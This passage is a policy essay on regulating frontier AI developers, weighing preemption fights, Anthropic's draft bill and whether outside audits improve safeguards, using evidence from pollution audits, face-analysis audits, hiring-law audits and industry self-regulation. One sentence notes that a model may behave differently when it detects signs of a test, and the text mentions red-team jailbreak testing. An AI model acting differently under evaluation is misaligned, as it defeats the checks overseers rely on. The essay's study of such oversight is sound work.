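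Opponents of state laws worry that companies will have to follow dozens of different rules. Londoño argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces them. He was responding to a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the framework as six principles for legislation and executive action against catastrophic risks and other harms.

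In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and the Institute for Family Studies asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. It wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

A reasonable compromise between these positions would be for Congress to replace state audits only once federal audits had begun. Companies would avoid paying for two similar audits, and the public would never be left without one. The House draft doesn't do this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that at least one safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

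Another House bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls it "a meaningful step forward" but thinks it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor who asks in September why a manager dismissed a warning in March will hear only the manager's later explanation.

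### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Some developers have proposed laws themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared on the day Trump signed his June order, outlines a federal framework. In October, Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

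In November, Amodei set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving evaluators some time to examine the stronger model first. He opposes a general pause.

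Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Anthropic would benefit from rules that it already meets and its rivals don't, and it has written its own bill.

The cost of audits does little to support the charge. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. Two a year would cost about 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the House draft would require to have an audit. That might be a nuisance, but it wouldn't drive the company out of the market. The effect of a waiting period is harder to judge. It would slow the leading developers first, including Anthropic, but it could also keep a slightly weaker rival from overtaking them.

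The charge is more serious when it concerns the details of the tests, because leading companies could shape them in their own favor. Critics of the planned Standards Authority fear this. Congress could reduce the risk by having a publicly funded agency write the criteria. Rejecting all outside checks because some companies support them would leave those companies to set their own rules.

### A public hazard scale

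*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, would have the government decide how dangerous each model is and how much protection it needs. Its principle is "the more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards". Federal standards experts, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

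This approach follows the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. Companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences. The paper also objects that protections written for makers of military equipment can shield an AI company when its model fails, even if the company should have foreseen the problem.

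A public scale would settle when a model becomes dangerous and what its developer must then do, both of which the accord leaves to each company. A developer couldn't quietly drop a threshold that its next model was about to cross, as xAI did between the draft and final versions of its policy. Auditors would also have a common standard, written by people outside the industry.

The agencies would, however, have to specify safeguards far in advance, and the difficulty of doing that led Anthropic to abandon fixed levels. Hacking ability can also jump within six months, as OpenAI's models showed on the UK institute's simulated network. The agencies could cope better if they fixed the results each level requires and revised the list of approved safeguards separately.

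## Whether outside checks change what companies do

A law can make a developer hire an auditor, but the public gains little unless the developer then strengthens its safeguards. The argument that outside checks will strengthen safeguards across the industry has five premises.

1. Checkers can tell strong safeguards from weak ones, and they report the difference honestly.
2. Their findings reach someone who can reward or punish the company.
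3. The reward or punishment outweighs the cost of better safeguards.
4. Companies with weak safeguards can't stay outside the system.
5. The check doesn't decay into paperwork.

If all five hold, strong safeguards become the cheapest choice for every developer and turn into an industry norm. If some hold only partly, some companies will improve and others won't. That would still be a success in many areas of regulation, but it does less to prevent misuse, because attackers blocked by careful companies can move to a careless one. Audits of frontier developers are too new to test the argument directly, so most of the evidence comes from factories, hiring software and an older kind of AI product.

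### Who pays the checker

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But the plants chose and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

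The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

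Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly showed pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the change in incentives explains the result better than a change in personnel. The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

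Under the House draft bill, each developer would choose its own licensed auditor, much as in Gujarat before the experiment. A similar reform for AI would have a public body assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy for AI audits, because two competent red teams may find different jailbreaks in the same model, whereas competent laboratories testing the same chimney should get similar readings. A repeat test could still expose an auditor who missed a jailbreak that anyone can find online.

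For frontier AI, tests by FAR.AI and AISI support the first premise where safeguards differ greatly. The premise is doubtful for well-protected models, on which the two organisations' results have differed. It is also doubtful for a model's own conduct, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Getting the findings to someone with power

In February 2018 researchers published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that their products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The companies had received the results privately about seven weeks earlier.

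Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again that August. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

This is encouraging evidence for public naming, but nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017. The study therefore shows that they were behind in 2018 but can't show whether they had improved more slowly. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the results, so it may already have been working on it.

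The named companies also had an unusually easy choice, because fixing the problem made their products better. Overall error rates on the test fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. But a stricter biology filter makes a chatbot slightly worse for most paying users, and companies may respond more slowly to embarrassment when the fix hurts sales.

Outside findings have led frontier developers to change their safeguards in at least two cases. Anthropic added a new classifier for Fable 5, and OpenAI made fixes to GPT-5.6. The finding about Anthropic's model reached a government that could stop sales, while the one about OpenAI's reached the company when it was about to release the product. Both developers also had a specific problem to fix, which is much easier to act on than a report that their safety management is poor.

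Many findings reach fewer people. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and Transluce can't publish what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include a duty to fix what a failed check found and ways to tell the relevant outsiders about the failure. Without them, the second premise is doubtful for the industry as a whole, even though it held in the two cases above.

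### Whether the penalty outweighs the cost

Honest audits in Gujarat also led factories to pollute less. Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), with nearly all of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

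The regulator's habits explain this pattern. It threatened to close the plant, or ordered the power company to disconnect it, in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. The owner of a plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the average effect is also uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influence it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate by a third to a half.

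A rough calculation shows how large a penalty would have to be to change a frontier developer's decision. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could strengthen its filters by delaying a model for a month, losing 5% of that month's revenue, or about $208 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue, so avoiding even a certain fine for one violation wouldn't justify the delay. With Europe's maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the fine by about 14 percentage points.

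The European penalty is therefore large enough to matter if companies expect the AI Office to use it. The office gained its power to fine only in August 2026, so this part of the third premise is untested. In Gujarat, the regulator's record of punishing the worst offenders mattered more than the severe penalties the rules allowed.

### Companies that stay outside

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13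 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the tool's output carries more weight than any other criterion or overrules other evidence, and each employer judges that for itself. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

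The published audits also looked suspiciously good. An auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer could owe at most about $547,500 a year for not publishing, while a published bad result could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more.

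At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly respond to a strict local rule by withholding a model from that market and selling it in others.

Frontier developers can less easily declare themselves exempt, because the main laws use computing power and revenue as thresholds. They can still avoid voluntary checks, as Meta did by refusing to sign the European code. In a comparison of trade associations' environmental codes, Nash points out that firms can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it. A developer outside an AI standards body could similarly benefit if the body made the public less worried about AI.

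Some industry leaders support outside checks. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has called for the leading American companies and several Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Until a measure like these takes effect, the fourth premise is doubtful. Even then, it would hold only for new models, not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

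### When a check becomes paperwork

Getting weak performers to join isn't enough if joining demands little of them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no numerical targets for reducing pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and through the 1990s the association expelled nobody for falling short.

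King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each facility reported to the federal government by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared each facility with others of its size and type. Firms in the self-regulation programme were dirtier than comparable firms when it began. These firms then improved no faster than firms outside the programme, and more slowly in some of the statistical models.

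The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members of Responsible Care improved at least as fast as members, so anyone who looked only at members might have credited the program with an industry-wide improvement. Studies of AI pledges also need to compare signatories with non-signatories. If every signatory of the White House accord has better filters in a year, the accord may not be the reason.

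The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier, and the models explain little of the variation between firms. The finding that members improved more slowly disappears when the researchers control for lasting differences between firms. The evidence is still good enough to reject the idea that the programme clearly reduced its members' emissions.

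The programme's managers later made it stricter. By 2002 they had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a defender quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that found his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping the programme fulfil its promise. An unflattering study can therefore help to repair a standard, but this repair came 13 years after the programme's launch, and a frontier AI model is usually out of date within a year.

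Compulsory checks can also weaken. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

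Most people also couldn't tell if an AI developer's biology filters had become weaker, so someone has to check the auditors without waiting for a complaint. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could do for AI what the surprise readings did in Gujarat if it repeats some of the auditors' tests and doesn't just read their reports.

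The fifth premise is untested for frontier AI because the first embedded assessments began only in the autumn of 2026. Experience in other fields suggests that checks weaken over time unless someone measures their results and re-evaluates the checkers.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's detailed study of INPO, which concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees studied only one industry, with no comparison group, and a government regulator was active throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The case still suggests what Responsible Care lacked.

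| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Few | 130 to 160 members, among about 1,500 firms | Few at the frontier, more a few months behind |
| Competition | Weak, because of government regulation | Stronger | Intense |
| Outside checks | Yes | Not required | Growing, but mostly with the company's consent |
| Regulator with power to stop a member | Yes | Not for breaches of the programme's codes | In the EU, yes. In the United States, only through laws written for other purposes |

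The last row probably matters most. Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a member to the Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Plant managers therefore knew that ignoring INPO could lead to a shutdown, although INPO had no power to order one.

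Like the nuclear power industry, frontier AI has a small number of companies with a common reputation, since a disaster caused by one developer's model would hurt them all. But AI companies face stronger competition. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, while a nuclear plant that closes for repairs doesn't usually lose its customers to a better reactor. An AI standards body could copy INPO's referrals by agreeing in advance which findings it will pass to a government. In the United States, the threat of referral would be weak unless Congress gave an agency clear authority to act.

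### Customers and insurers

Without such a regulator, much depends on commercial pressure, which has so far been weak. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of attendees at a Glasgow workshop co-hosted by the nonprofit Partnership on AI named low demand for assurance as one of the field's biggest gaps. The organisation attributes the low demand to unclear rules, little awareness of what assurance offers, worries about exposing confidential systems, and limited knowledge of new risks. Buyers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service, although safeguards often fail only after a model's release.

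People at such a workshop are not a random sample, and many of them would gain from higher demand. They also work with companies that use AI as well as companies that build it. Even so, they would know if many customers wanted audits. When asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, for example through registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for systems that had passed a check.

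Large customers could refuse to buy a model without an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Their proposal isn't evidence that any developer has strengthened a safeguard to win a contract. Business buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, which helps explain why companies obtain one, but the report mainly covers the security of the buyers' data.

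Customers have much weaker reasons to demand good misuse filters. A bank that buys a chatbot suffers directly when the filters block its security team, while the harm from a stranger's biological weapon falls on everyone. Without outside pressure, buyers may push for looser filters. Anthropic's recent models block far fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, probably partly because paying customers complained. Government buyers are the most likely exception, because governments have to deal with the consequences of an attack.

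An insurer has a direct interest in preventing the losses it covers. It can charge less for better safeguards or require tests before it provides cover, as the insurance company behind the AIUC-1 standard does for AI agents. An insurer has less influence over safeguards against rare catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out up to $1 billion, and better safeguards lower the yearly chance of a full payout from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The insurer's expected yearly cost falls from $1 million to $100,000, so it could cut the annual premium by about $900,000. That saving is far smaller than the $208 million that a month's delay cost the developer in the earlier example.

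Excluding AI harm from ordinary business policies could make insurance more or less effective at improving safeguards. A developer may respond by buying special cover from an insurer that inspects its safeguards, or it may go without cover and avoid inspection by an insurer. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier companies that want public contracts to carry explicit cover for AI risks. The requirement would prevent those companies from going uninsured. But it too is a recommendation, and insurance remains untested as a way to improve a frontier developer's safeguards.

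### Lawsuits, rankings, investors and staff

Liability can give a company a reason to prevent harm, because victims may sue. It works best for harms that are common and easy to trace. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit accounts for only part of the harm. Victims might also struggle to prove that an attacker who used the company's model couldn't have got the same help from another one.

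The New York employers who kept their audits private point to another problem. A company has a reason not to commission an audit if a report criticising its safeguards can help someone sue it. A law could avoid this by making the audit compulsory and treating a missing report as evidence against the company. Legal protection for companies that pass an audit would also encourage audits, but it would give those companies less reason to fix anything the auditor missed.

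Of the outside checks, public rankings have the best evidence behind them, because of the face-analysis study. Frontier AI now has several, including FAR.AI's leaderboard and the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. Every company's models change within months for many reasons, so a change in the next round of results might not be due to the rankings. FAR.AI could run a better test than the face-analysis study by attacking a larger group of models, publishing the results for a random half of the developers, and repeating the attacks on everyone's next models. The drawback is that it could not publish the weaknesses it found in the other half's models for some months, though it could tell those developers privately.

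The attacks in the second round would also have to be partly new, so that developers couldn't simply prepare for them. The face-analysis researchers took a similar precaution by not giving the companies their set of photographs.

Investors could charge careless developers more for capital, but they may misjudge which developers are careful. King and Lenox mention that some socially responsible funds favoured companies that adopted trade associations' standards. Choosing members of Responsible Care would have led these funds to firms that were dirtier than average. An investor who judges AI developers by the pledges they sign could make the same mistake.

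The timing of Anthropic's pause in general releases is weak evidence that fear of bad publicity before its planned share sale influenced the company. Dario Amodei announced the pause 12 days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with that explanation. But Amodei gave a different reason, and he had been arguing for a slower pace before the statement appeared.

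Staff have an advantage over all these groups because they can see a weak safeguard before release. Frontier developers also depend on a small number of specialists whom rivals would gladly hire. An outside audit could help an engineer who has been warning about a filter, since managers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as one person's opinion. Outsiders can rarely observe such arguments, so it is hard to establish how staff pressure affects particular safeguards. Auditors could ask employees which warnings managers overruled, then check whether the next audit finds the same problems.
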